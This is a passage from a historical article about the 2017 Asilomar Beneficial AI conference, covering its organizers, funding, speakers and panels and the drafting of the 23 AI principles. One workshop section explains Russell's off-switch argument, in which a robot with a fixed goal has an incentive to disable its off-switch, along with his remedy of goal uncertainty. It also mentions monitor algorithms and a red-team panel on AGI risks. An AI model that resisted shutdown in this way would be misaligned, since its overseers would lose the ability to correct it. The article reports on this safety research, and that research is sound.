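# The 2017 Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI: Its Organizers, Its Speakers and the 23 Principles

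## The Future of Life Institute and the people who convened the conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small American nonprofit, organized Beneficial AI 2017, an invitation-only conference on the future of artificial intelligence. The conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference ground on the California coast near Monterey, and brought together AI researchers, company heads, economists, lawyers, philosophers and a few officials. Its best-known product is the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements on how people should develop and use AI. FLI prepared the drafts, the attendees amended them, and thousands of people who did not attend have since signed the principles.

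Five people founded FLI in March 2014. The *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* lists them as Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist. They wanted to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers) from powerful technologies, including advanced AI.

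FLI was a small organization run mostly by an unpaid board and volunteers, with help from what its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) called "a very small group of full-time employees". It spent $2.6 million in 2016 and, according to its *2017 Annual Report* (2018), $2 million in 2017, most of it on research grants. Its expenses for 2024 were $17.4 million, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

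Tegmark was the most visible of the five founders in 2017. As FLI's president, he welcomed the guests at Asilomar and moderated the panel on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. In August he published *Life 3.0*, a popular book on the subject, and dedicated it to "the FLI team, who made everything possible" (Tegmark, 2017). Its epilogue describes how the institute came about. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, Tegmark was deeply moved during a visit to London's Science Museum, first by the long history of technical progress and then by the thought that it might end with machines replacing humans altogether. He resolved to put his effort into FLI and AI safety. The epilogue also covers the institute's two AI conferences.

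Krakovna, a Harvard student when FLI began, had joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, by January 2017. She gave a talk on the first morning and sat on a panel about technical safety research. Aguirre helped organize the event and joined a workshop discussion on prediction, which Tallinn moderated. Chita-Tegmark was also an organizer but had no slot on the program. Tallinn also gave money and spoke.

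### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

Asilomar was a sequel to "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a meeting of 79 people that FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) says that Tallinn "single handedly funded" it. To encourage candid discussion, the organizers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The sessions covered AI's effect on the economy, how and when someone might build human-level AI, whether an "intelligence explosion" (AI improving itself at a runaway pace) was science or fiction, and what the law should do. FLI kept nearly the same order of sessions in 2017.

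An open letter came out of the meeting within days. In its mild text, which appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the signers recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, including all three founders of DeepMind, and the total later passed 8,600. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted a longer list of research questions to accompany the letter, with help from the people who had been in San Juan. The list appears in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

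On 15 January 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, announced a gift of $10 million to FLI for research grants. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reported that Musk said he made the gift because leading AI researchers were calling safety important and he agreed with them. Most of the money was to go to technical work and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015).

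About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and FLI had set aside $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the applications and added $1,186,000 because it decided that good ones would otherwise go unfunded. In July 2015 FLI announced awards to 37 teams, worth about $7.1 million. The largest, $1.5 million, went to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for a research center on AI strategy.

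Open Philanthropy was pleased with the outcome but acknowledged some problems. The timetable was tight, some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and deep learning (the neural-network method behind most of the recent progress in AI) was somewhat under-represented among the winners. FLI used the Asilomar conference partly to reach the people its grants had missed. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known researchers in deep learning, were not in Puerto Rico, but both spoke at Asilomar in 2017.

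FLI originally planned to hold its second conference in 2016, at an estimated cost of at least $150,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support*, the write-up of a $100,000 grant. FLI held the conference in the first week of 2017 instead. It spent about $156,000 on conferences in 2016, or 6% of its spending that year, mostly to prepare for Asilomar. Its 2017 conference spending also went mainly to Asilomar, so the total cost must have been well above the early estimate.

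The organizers met again partly so that the 37 teams could present their results, at a two-day workshop directly before the main event. They also wanted to find out how much AI researchers agreed on. In the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they wrote that they hoped to discern the field's "shared vision for AI, should it exist".

In his message for 2017, Tegmark called the Puerto Rico letter vague and said that the Asilomar principles "had real teeth" because they mention superintelligence, existential risk and AI that improves itself. The letter was vague, but the research document attached to it already had a long-term section, in which Russell and colleagues discussed both superintelligent machines and an intelligence explosion. In 2017 FLI put these topics in the text people were signing, so a cautious researcher could no longer treat them as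 part of an attachment written by others.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, considers the Puerto Rico meeting a landmark. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) traces the 8,000-signature letter and a research agenda to it. Belfield's employer, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had helped FLI organize the meeting, so this assessment is not fully independent. It is documented, however, that the letter, the gift and the grants came in that order within seven months.

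### The 1975 meeting at the same place

Biologists already knew the name Asilomar. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium, and colleagues worried about what would happen if such a hybrid got out. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments of this kind, called recombinant DNA research, and all of them did. Scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, with some lawyers, officials and reporters, to decide whether to lift the moratorium. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts how they ended it and recommended safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding. Asilomar therefore came to stand for researchers who restrained themselves before an accident forced them to. People worried about AI were already studying this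 precedent before 2017. Katja Grace wrote her history for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety group in Berkeley, to see what it could teach them, and she attended the 2017 conference as one of FLI's grant recipients. The 1975 participants had a moratorium in force and particular experiments to rule on, which those in 2017 did not.

### Organizers and sponsors

Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, the conference's web page, lists a scientific organizing committee of seven:

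- Erik Brynjolfsson, a professor at MIT's business school who writes on technology and work
- Eric Horvitz of Microsoft
- Peter Norvig, director of research at Google
- Francesca Rossi of the University of Padua and IBM, president of the main international AI conference
- Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley
- Bart Selman of Cornell University
- Max Tegmark, the only FLI founder on the committee

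These were establishment figures in AI. Russell and Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook. Horvitz and Selman had chaired a panel on AI's long-term future for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2008 and 2009. A subgroup of that panel reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but recommended more research on it. So FLI had not chosen only committee members who shared its worries.

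All seven had served on the Puerto Rico committee, which had eleven members. The four who did not serve again were DeepMind's founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) and the roboticist Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. The three founders still spoke at Asilomar.

The nine local organizers were Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Ariel Conn, Tucker Davey, Lucas Perry, Krakovna, Janos Kramar, Richard Mallah and Tegmark. Six had done the same job in Puerto Rico. Four were founders of FLI, and Conn, Davey, Perry and Mallah belonged to its core team. Conn does not explain how the committee and the local organizers divided the work, or which of them drew up the guest list.

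The conference had five sponsors: the investor Alexander Tamas; the MIT-based Center for Brains, Minds and Machines; Musk; Tallinn; and the Open Philanthropy Project. Conn does not say how much each gave. Open Philanthropy became a sponsor even though FLI had told it in 2016 that it expected to find the conference money elsewhere. Good Ventures lists further support for FLI in May 2017.

Several people were on more than one side of the arrangement.

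| Person | Part in convening the meeting | Money | On the conference program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | FLI founder and president, scientific committee, local organizer | None listed | Welcome, moderator |
| Jaan Tallinn | FLI founder | Sponsor in 2015 and 2017 | Speaker, panelist |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | FLI founder, local organizer | None listed | Speaker, panelist |
| Elon Musk | None listed | Sponsor; gave $10 million for FLI's grants | Panelist |
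| Stuart Russell | Scientific committee | FLI grant of $342,727 | Speaker, panelist |
| Francesca Rossi | Scientific committee | FLI grant of $275,000 | Panelist |
| Bart Selman | Scientific committee | FLI grant of $24,950 | Panelist |

Three of the seven scientific organizers held FLI grants, and Musk was the main source of that grant money. The committee lent FLI scientific standing but was not independent of it. FLI published these details itself, and some overlap between organizers and grantees was hard to avoid in a field as small as AI safety was in 2017.

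### Who came

The number of attendees is uncertain. FLI gave it as "about 160" in one annual report and 146 in the next. Conn's lists, which caption a group photograph, have 83 people standing, 58 sitting and 16 absent from the picture. That makes 157 entries, one of which is only a question mark. The lists omit Hassabis, who gave a talk, and Rao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who was on a panel. Adding those two gives 159, close to FLI's first figure. The lower figure may exclude staff and companions, but that is a guess. Horvitz, who helped organize the conference, is on neither the lists nor the program, so it is unclear whether he attended.

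Comparing the captions from the two meetings shows that 47 of the 79 people from Puerto Rico came back. About 110 were new.

The lists don't include affiliations, but the conference program does for most speakers. Google and DeepMind had eight people on the program, the most of any company, and Google's co-founder Larry Page attended but wasn't scheduled to speak. Facebook, Apple, IBM, Microsoft, LinkedIn and the Chinese search company Baidu also had speakers. OpenAI, then a nonprofit a little over a year old, had Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The academics came mostly from well-known American and British universities, including MIT, Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge.

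Safety organizations were well represented, though they were tiny next to the companies. The conference and workshop programs listed four people from MIRI. All three founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), including Tallinn, gave talks or sat on panels, according to the center's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017).

Only two speakers represented public bodies. Jason Matheny came from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and Irakli Beridze came from the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice. Neither body makes law or regulates companies. Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union had one panelist each.

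Many guests had no professional tie to AI, including the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the blogger Scott Alexander. When Alexander was invited, he protested that he was unqualified, but the organizers told him they wanted people from diverse fields. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, published on Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes sharing a car from the airport with the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, a UN weapons inspector who had argued with Saddam Hussein, and two computer scientists. He also noticed that many of the AI researchers there were public skeptics about superintelligence.

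Alexander wrote that the attendees were "mostly Americans and Europeans" and that some had good connections in their own governments, but that they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. The program lists only one Chinese organization, Baidu, and no Russian ones. The lack of contacts bothered people at the time because one of the subjects under discussion was how to keep rival countries from racing to build superintelligence and skipping the safety tests. Alexander ended that part of his post by asking any Chinese or Russian AI scientists reading it to get in touch.

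## The program, the speakers and the panels

FLI's grant recipients gathered at Asilomar on 3 January and spent the next two days presenting their research to one another. The main conference opened with a reception on the evening of the 5th and ended at lunch on the 8th. Both events included breakout sessions, and the conference guests discussed the draft principles in some of theirs.

### The grant recipients' workshop

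The workshop began with value learning, the problem of how a machine can work out what people want when nobody can write it down completely. In *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, the slides for her talk to the conference guests on the 6th, Krakovna (2017) sorted the proposals into two groups. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Paul Christiano of OpenAI wanted machines to learn from human behavior or feedback. Evans worked on how to do this when people act inconsistently and against their own interests. Francesca Rossi of IBM and Padua, Vincent Conitzer of Duke and Adrian Weller of Cambridge looked for ways to build morality into machines. For example, Rossi proposed writing ethical laws as constraints, and Conitzer proposed finding patterns in people's ethical decisions and giving those to the machine.

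Russell's contribution included a short mathematical argument about off-switches. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off-switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) proposed leaving the robot uncertain about the goal. Suppose the robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to its owner. It can act at once, which is worth the average of U. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the owner will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative. If the robot thinks +10 and −6 are equally likely, acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 5. Waiting is never worth less than either alternative, so the robot has no reason to resist being switched off.

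The proof assumes that the owner uses the switch only when that leads to a better outcome. Russell knew this was a strong assumption, because the same slides describe humans as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed". Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the technical people at the conference thought the general idea could work but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) from the ground up.

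The talks on the afternoon of the 4th covered systems that modify themselves and verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. The speakers included Bart Selman of Cornell, Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Katja Grace of MIRI. Ramana Kumar, of the Australian research group Data61, was building a formal model to study systems that reason about themselves. Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA took the more practical approach of letting a system change itself in small steps and testing each one.

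The subject on the morning of the 5th was control, particularly how a system can tell that it is in an unfamiliar situation. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University proposed using a second algorithm to monitor the first for signs that it was extrapolating. His colleague Fuxin Li proposed forbidding extrapolation altogether. Brian Ziebart, listed under Chicago, suggested that the system assume the worst case consistent with its past observations.

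A "red-team" panel came next, named after the practice of attacking a plan to find its faults. Dario Amodei (OpenAI), Eric Drexler (MIT), Jan Leike (Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind), Percy Liang (Stanford) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (MIRI) discussed what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in all areas. Conn's schedule doesn't link to slides or recordings of any of the workshop's panels.

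Most of the last afternoon was about governance, and the speakers included Nick Bostrom of Oxford, Wendell Wallach of Yale and Moshe Vardi of Rice. Two of the talks were about autonomous weapons. Heather Roff of Oxford and Arizona State was trying to define "meaningful human control" over them, and Peter Asaro of the New School asked who is responsible for what they do.

### The conference sessions

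| Session | Speakers and panelists, with their affiliations in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 6 January, morning: progress since Puerto Rico | Erik Brynjolfsson (MIT), Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Viktoriya Krakovna (DeepMind, FLI), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Ryan Calo (University of Washington) |
| 6 January, afternoon: the economy | Daniela Rus and Andrew McAfee (MIT), Andrew Ng (Baidu), Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind), Moshe Vardi (Rice), Peter Norvig and Eric Schmidt (Google), Jeffrey Sachs (Columbia), Reid Hoffman (LinkedIn), Daniel Kahneman |
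| 7 January, morning: human-level AI | Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), Ray Kurzweil (Google), Yann LeCun (Facebook, NYU), Anca Dragan (Berkeley), Jürgen Schmidhuber (Swiss AI Lab), Tom Gruber (Apple), Oren Etzioni (Allen Institute), Guru Banavar (IBM), Bengio |
| 7 January, afternoon: superintelligence | Talks by Shane Legg (DeepMind), Nick Bostrom (Oxford) and Jaan Tallinn (CSER, FLI); the superintelligence panel; a technical panel with Legg, Krakovna, Dario Amodei (OpenAI), Nate Soares (MIRI), Richard Mallah (FLI) and Stefano Ermon (Stanford) |
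| 8 January, morning: law, policy and ethics | Matt Scherer (attorney), Heather Roff (Oxford), Martin Rees and Huw Price (Cambridge), Jason Matheny (IARPA), Kate Crawford (Microsoft, MIT), Kent Walker (Google), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Wendell Wallach (Yale), Margaret Boden (Sussex) and others |

Most of the economists believed that machines were already putting people out of work, according to Alexander's account on Slate Star Codex. One of them used the horse to explain why past inventions might be a poor guide to the effects of AI. The stirrup and the railroad increased the number of horses, but the car reduced it. Inventions like the sewing machine may likewise have increased the demand for human workers, while AI may reduce it. Alexander worried that economists who go to AI conferences are a biased sample, so he checked a standing survey of the profession and found that economists in general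 were uncertain but leaned the same way. Many people at Asilomar were optimistic about teaching displaced truck drivers to program. Alexander wanted to ask how that would work when 30 to 50 percent of children fail high-school algebra, but the panel had changed the subject by the time he found the figure.

The next morning's session covered the remaining obstacles to human-level AI. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) argued that machines lacked common sense and could only get it by learning to predict the world from observation. He supported this by comparing how much information different systems receive. A system that learns from rewards receives a few bits per trial, one that learns from labeled examples receives between 10 and 10,000, and one that predicts the next frames of a video receives millions, although they are unreliable. He therefore compared intelligence to a cake, with prediction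 as the sponge, labeled examples as the icing and reward as the cherry.

LeCun finished with safety, proposing that a machine's objective have two parts, a fixed safeguard that he called "the instinct" and a part learned from its human trainers. He remarked on the slide that for once he was agreeing with Russell. They did agree about the learned part, but LeCun wanted to hardwire the safeguard, while Russell's answer to the off-switch problem was to give the robot no fixed objective at all.

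Bostrom spoke that afternoon about how openly developers should share their science, code and data. Bostrom (2017), in *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, estimated that the leading developer might be a couple of years ahead of its nearest rival in a secretive world and a few months ahead in an open one. A small lead makes it harder for one group to keep all the benefits, but it also leaves no time for caution. Bostrom described three situations in which he thought this lack of time would be fatal. Safety might take significant extra work after the AI is finished. Safe operation might at first make the system perform worse, so that careful developers fall behind. Or the "vulnerable world hypothesis" might be true, meaning that at some level of technology, any small group of competent people could destroy the world, whatever everyone else did. He recommended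 openness for now, along with preparations for trusted groups to pool their research later, hold back dangerous results and commit credibly to sharing the benefits.

### "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?"

The panel that followed is the best-known session of the conference. Max Tegmark moderated, and the nine panelists were Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Ray Kurzweil, Demis Hassabis, the writer Sam Harris, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher David Chalmers of New York University, Bart Selman and Jaan Tallinn.

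Tegmark first asked whether superintelligence is possible. Metz (2018), in the New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, describes the panelists passing the microphone along and each answering "Yes" until it reached Musk, who said "No". The audience laughed because everyone knew Musk thought superintelligence was both possible and very dangerous. Tegmark also asked whether it will happen. According to the Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*, everyone said yes except Bostrom, who said "probably", and Musk, who was again joking. Harris added that only a catastrophe or some other world-changing event could prevent it.

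Journalists treated this as significant. The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn’t kill us* (2017) concluded from it that there no longer seemed to be a debate about whether computers would surpass people. But these were nine panelists at an invitation-only meeting, and several were known for taking the subject seriously.

The panelists disagreed about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tegmark, who asked the question, said the answer makes a huge difference. Musk thought an AI as smart as the most inventive human might need only days to outdo all of humanity combined.

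The rest of the panel expected the step to take years, according to *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017), a post on the technology blog 33rd Square. The Marketing AI Institute reports that "others" also said days, but it quotes only Musk. Selman doubted that there would be a single moment to measure from, since AI would pass humans in different areas at different times. Kurzweil expected people to argue about whether AGI had arrived until they realized that it had been around for a few years.

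The panelists were discussing the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, not when human-level AI would arrive. The Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, an advocacy group's post with a rough transcript, nonetheless says they all agreed that superintelligence "may be just years or a decade away". In remarks that Big Think transcribed, Harris argued that even a long wait should comfort nobody, because people who relax when they hear that AI is 50 or 100 years off are assuming that this is long enough to learn how to build it safely.

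The panelists' hopes differed more than their predictions. Musk wanted a fast connection between brains and computers, and AI that anyone could have. He quoted Lord Acton on freedom as the distribution of power, and warned that a small group with sole control of AI could become dictators. Metz notes that a few months later Musk unveiled Neuralink, a company that aims to connect brains to computers. Bostrom hoped for a slow transition, and thought it was most likely to happen if the leading developer was far enough ahead to pause for a few months. These hopes are hard to reconcile, because making AI widely available would remove that lead, which is itself the kind of concentrated power Musk feared.

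Hassabis thought the leading developers should agree on safety procedures, and perhaps even agree to spend three years verifying their systems. He warned of a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening and safety gets cut", a line Dafoe later quoted on a slide. Hassabis expected such a race to be especially hard to prevent between governments. Kurzweil pointed out that perfectly safe AI would be little help if the political system had become totalitarian. Chalmers, according to Big Think's *Jaan Tallinn*, warned of a future dominated by AI in which nothing is conscious.

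The Trustless Computing Association also quotes an unnamed speaker calling for regulation, who is "not the biggest fan of regulators" but deals with them all the time in the car industry. The speaker is almost certainly Musk, who, according to Big Think, looked to government regulation to reduce the dangers. He described AI as a "public risk", like aircraft, drugs and food.

### Law, policy and ethics

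Matt Scherer, who worked at the law firm Buchanan Angeli Altschul & Sullivan, defined that phrase the next morning. In *Public Risk Management for A.I*, Scherer (2017) called something a public risk if it is mass-produced or widely distributed and the people it might harm have no control over it. His examples were nuclear technology, environmental threats and consumer goods. The definition matters to the case for regulation because people cannot protect themselves from such a risk by being careful.

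Three panels followed, on policy, law and ethics. Alexander found that many of the lawyers and political scientists at the conference focused on autonomous weapons. He also heard repeated worries about systems whose decisions nobody can explain. On Slate Star Codex, he gave the example of a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and learns that nobody can find out.

### The confidentiality rule

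FLI ran the conference under what it called a "FrieNDA", a pun on "friend" and "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). It published slides and videos only with the speaker's approval. Conn expected to post almost everything, and most of the talks and panels are public. There is no link beside Legg's talk on superintelligence or Roff's on 8 January, but this does not prove that either speaker refused permission.

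The larger gap in the record is what people said off stage. The rule discouraged guests from reporting who said what, so Alexander, who wrote the fullest account by a participant, attributes most opinions to "an economist" or "one reinforcement learning expert". Readers cannot tell how senior these people were, or whether the skeptics spoke as freely off stage as the enthusiasts did on it.

### How much people agreed

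Alexander called the conference partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". The audience particularly liked a talk that urged researchers to stop treating the subject as taboo. It included the story of a postdoc who studied AI safety in secret from his professor, and later learned that the professor was doing the same. Alexander thought the program also helped, because it put an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of days of accepted topics, such as autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, so a cautious researcher could claim to have come for those. Prestigious people then heard other prestigious people call for safety research, and heard the audience applaud. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that this persuaded everyone that everyone agreed, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

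Some later evidence supports his doubt. Metz reports that in March 2018, at a private conference in Palm Springs, Oren Etzioni took the microphone and criticized Sam Harris for three minutes. Etzioni said that today's systems were too limited to justify worrying about superintelligence, and that the worry was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Both men had been panelists at Asilomar on the same day 14 months earlier. Hassabis, who had shared the stage with Musk, told Metz that he considered both Musk's views and Mark Zuckerberg's dismissal of the danger extreme. These disagreements are compatible with support for safety research, which people can want for many reasons, but they suggest that the speakers on stage agreed on less than they appeared to.

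Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, complained to Gizmodo that there had been a lot of talk about aligning AI with human values but "little discussion of ...". He thought technologists were understandably uncomfortable with the question, but that an AI perfectly aligned with the wrong values would be a terrible technology or even a weapon. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he made the same point about Russell's work, saying that people hold a range of values and some of those values are bad.

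Lin was a little hard on the program, which had a panel on ethics and several grant recipients working on moral judgment. In his conference slides, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), Russell lists human nastiness and disagreement among the difficulties and asks where value systems come from. But his method takes human behavior as the best evidence of human values, and someone still has to decide whose behavior a machine should learn from and what to do when people want incompatible things.

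## How the 23 principles were drafted and what they say

FLI wrote the first version of the principles before the Asilomar conference. According to its page on the process, the organizers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it. They then looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles. FLI does not name the reports or the people who condensed the list. Patrick Lin, the philosopher from California Polytechnic, told Conn that Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House had already published their own principles. He signed FLI's list partly because he saw it as "something like a meta-analysis" of such proposals rather than another competitor.

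Next, FLI surveyed the people it had invited, asking for improvements and for principles it had missed. It used their answers to revise the list heavily for the meeting. At this stage, FLI still decided which suggestions to adopt and how to word them.

At Asilomar, small breakout groups of attendees discussed the drafts, improved some, added several new principles and in a few cases wrote competing versions of the same one. They had four hours at most, since Conn's schedule has two hours of breakout sessions on 6 January and two on the 7th. FLI presumably turned the groups' notes into a single questionnaire, because it ran the survey that followed, in which all the attendees rated each version of each principle. FLI kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

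The attendees had real influence because they could rewrite, add and reject principles. But FLI chose the starting list, controlled the text between rounds and set the level of support a principle needed to be adopted. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced the principles as "developed and agreed by AI leaders and scholars", which leaves out FLI's role.

FLI's page on the process is dated 18 January 2017, but FLI has rewritten it since. The page now calls the principles "one of the most influential sets of governance principles", a judgment nobody could have made ten days after the conference. Some of the original wording survives in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), where the organizers describe "a palpable sense of shared mission" and hope that the principles will provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals".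 Neither passage is on the page today. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, a critique by Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (June 2018), quotes part of the first passage, which suggests that FLI changed the page after that. The surviving passages are about mood and purpose, so the detailed account of the drafting comes from FLI's later version. They also show that in 2017 FLI presented the list more modestly, as something to argue about.

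In a Slate Star Codex post written at the time, Scott Alexander described the breakout discussions. He wrote that most of the drafts were "generic platitudes", such as that everybody should share in the benefits of AI, and that watching "a bunch of geniuses" debate them was hilarious. He compared it to a sensory deprivation tank, where people with too little to look at start to hallucinate. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated his table, explained the moral idea behind each suggestion, and led the group to what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer. The quality of the discussion, and perhaps its result, varied a good deal between tables. Alexander's friends at other tables saw everything from eye-rolling to strong emotional investment, and his girlfriend reported that some tables "did everything short of come to blows".

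### The 90% rule

FLI has not said how many people answered the final survey. If it was 157, the number of entries on Conn's attendee lists, a principle would have needed 142 supporters to reach 90%, and any 16 people could have blocked it.

FLI applied the 90% rule to each principle separately, so the rule does not establish that 90% of the attendees endorsed the whole list. With 157 voters, a principle could pass even if 15 rejected it. Across 23 principles that allows 345 rejections, enough for every attendee to have rejected two, though that is unlikely.

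The rule also makes mild wording more likely to pass. A specific demand, such as a ban, a deadline or a duty on a particular kind of company, gives somebody a reason to object, and one objector in ten is enough to defeat it. People who disagree about what to do can all accept a general statement. Where the breakout groups had written competing versions, the vaguer one probably had the advantage. Gizmodo reported in 2017 that the discussions were often contentious before a high level of consensus emerged. Some of that consensus may have come from dropping the disputed points.

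It is unclear whether the organizers chose the 90% threshold before the survey or after seeing the results. If they chose it afterwards, it mostly describes how the vote went, rather than setting a test that the drafts might have failed.

Agreement at Asilomar is weak evidence of agreement among AI researchers. FLI chose the guests, some of whom had attended its earlier conference in Puerto Rico, and many were not AI researchers. A principle could pass with up to 15 dissenters. If half of the 157 guests were AI researchers and all 15 dissenters were among them, a principle could pass with the support of only 81% of the researchers. People who thought the subject silly were also less likely to accept an invitation. The public had no part in the drafting either, as Blue and Hogan (2024) object in *Getting democracy wrong*.

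The Future of Life Institute does not appear to have published the drafts, the response counts or the rejected principles. Its index of follow-up material, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, has 14 articles and 15 interviews but no survey results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which principles passed unanimously and which barely passed. They also cannot see the rejected principles, which might have been more informative than the accepted ones.

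### The text

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides the final list into three groups: research issues (1 to 5), ethics and values (6 to 18) and longer-term issues (19 to 23). The table gives each principle in shortened form.

| No. | Title | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research Goal | Research should aim at beneficial intelligence, not "undirected intelligence" |
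| 2 | Research Funding | Money for research on beneficial use should accompany investment in AI |
| 3 | Science-Policy Link | Researchers and policy-makers should have a healthy exchange |
| 4 | Research Culture | Researchers and developers should cooperate, trust one another and be transparent |
| 5 | Race Avoidance | Teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards |
| 6 | Safety | Systems should be safe and secure as long as they operate, verifiably so where feasible |
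| 7 | Failure Transparency | If a system causes harm, people should be able to find out why |
| 8 | Judicial Transparency | A system involved in court decisions should give reasons that a competent human authority can audit |
| 9 | Responsibility | Designers and builders have a responsibility to shape the moral consequences of advanced AI |
| 10 | Value Alignment | The goals and behavior of highly autonomous systems should reliably match human values |
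| 11 | Human Values | Systems should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
| 12 | Personal Privacy | People should have a right to see and control the data they generate |
| 13 | Liberty and Privacy | Applying AI to personal data must not unreasonably restrict liberty |
| 14 | Shared Benefit | AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible |
| 15 | Shared Prosperity | All of humanity should share in the wealth that AI creates |
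| 16 | Human Control | Humans should choose whether and how to hand decisions to AI |
| 17 | Non-subversion | Those who control advanced AI should improve civic processes, not subvert them |
| 18 | AI Arms Race | There should be no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| 19 | Capability Caution | We should not make strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI |
| 20 | Importance | Advanced AI could change the history of life, and deserves matching care and resources |
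| 21 | Risks | Planning and mitigation must match the expected impact of AI's risks |
| 22 | Recursive Self-Improvement | Systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly must have strict controls |
| 23 | Common Good | Superintelligence should serve widely shared ideals and all of humanity |

Nearly all of the principles use "should". Only principles 13, 21 and 22 use "must", and the last two are in the long-term group, which a skeptical researcher would have found hardest to endorse.

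Few of the principles make clear who has to act. Principle 5 is addressed to development teams and principle 9 to designers and builders, but principle 15 holds that humanity should share in the prosperity AI creates without specifying whether companies, tax authorities or someone else should share it out. Yoshua Bengio thought principle 15 was central to safety as well as fairness, because he expected more people to misuse AI in a violent and unequal society.

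The principles on transparency are narrower than their titles. Within weeks, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin pointed out that they cover only harm and court decisions. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he argued that much of what advanced AI does will be too complex and subtle for people to notice. If so, principle 7 is of limited help, because people have to notice a harm before they can investigate it.

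### Five principles in detail

**Race Avoidance (5).** The title is broader than the text, which allows teams to race as fast as they like as long as they cooperate enough to keep up "safety standards". The principle does not specify those standards, and it gives no guidance to a careful team whose rivals refuse to cooperate. That was the difficult case in Bostrom's talk, where a developer with only a small lead had no time for caution.

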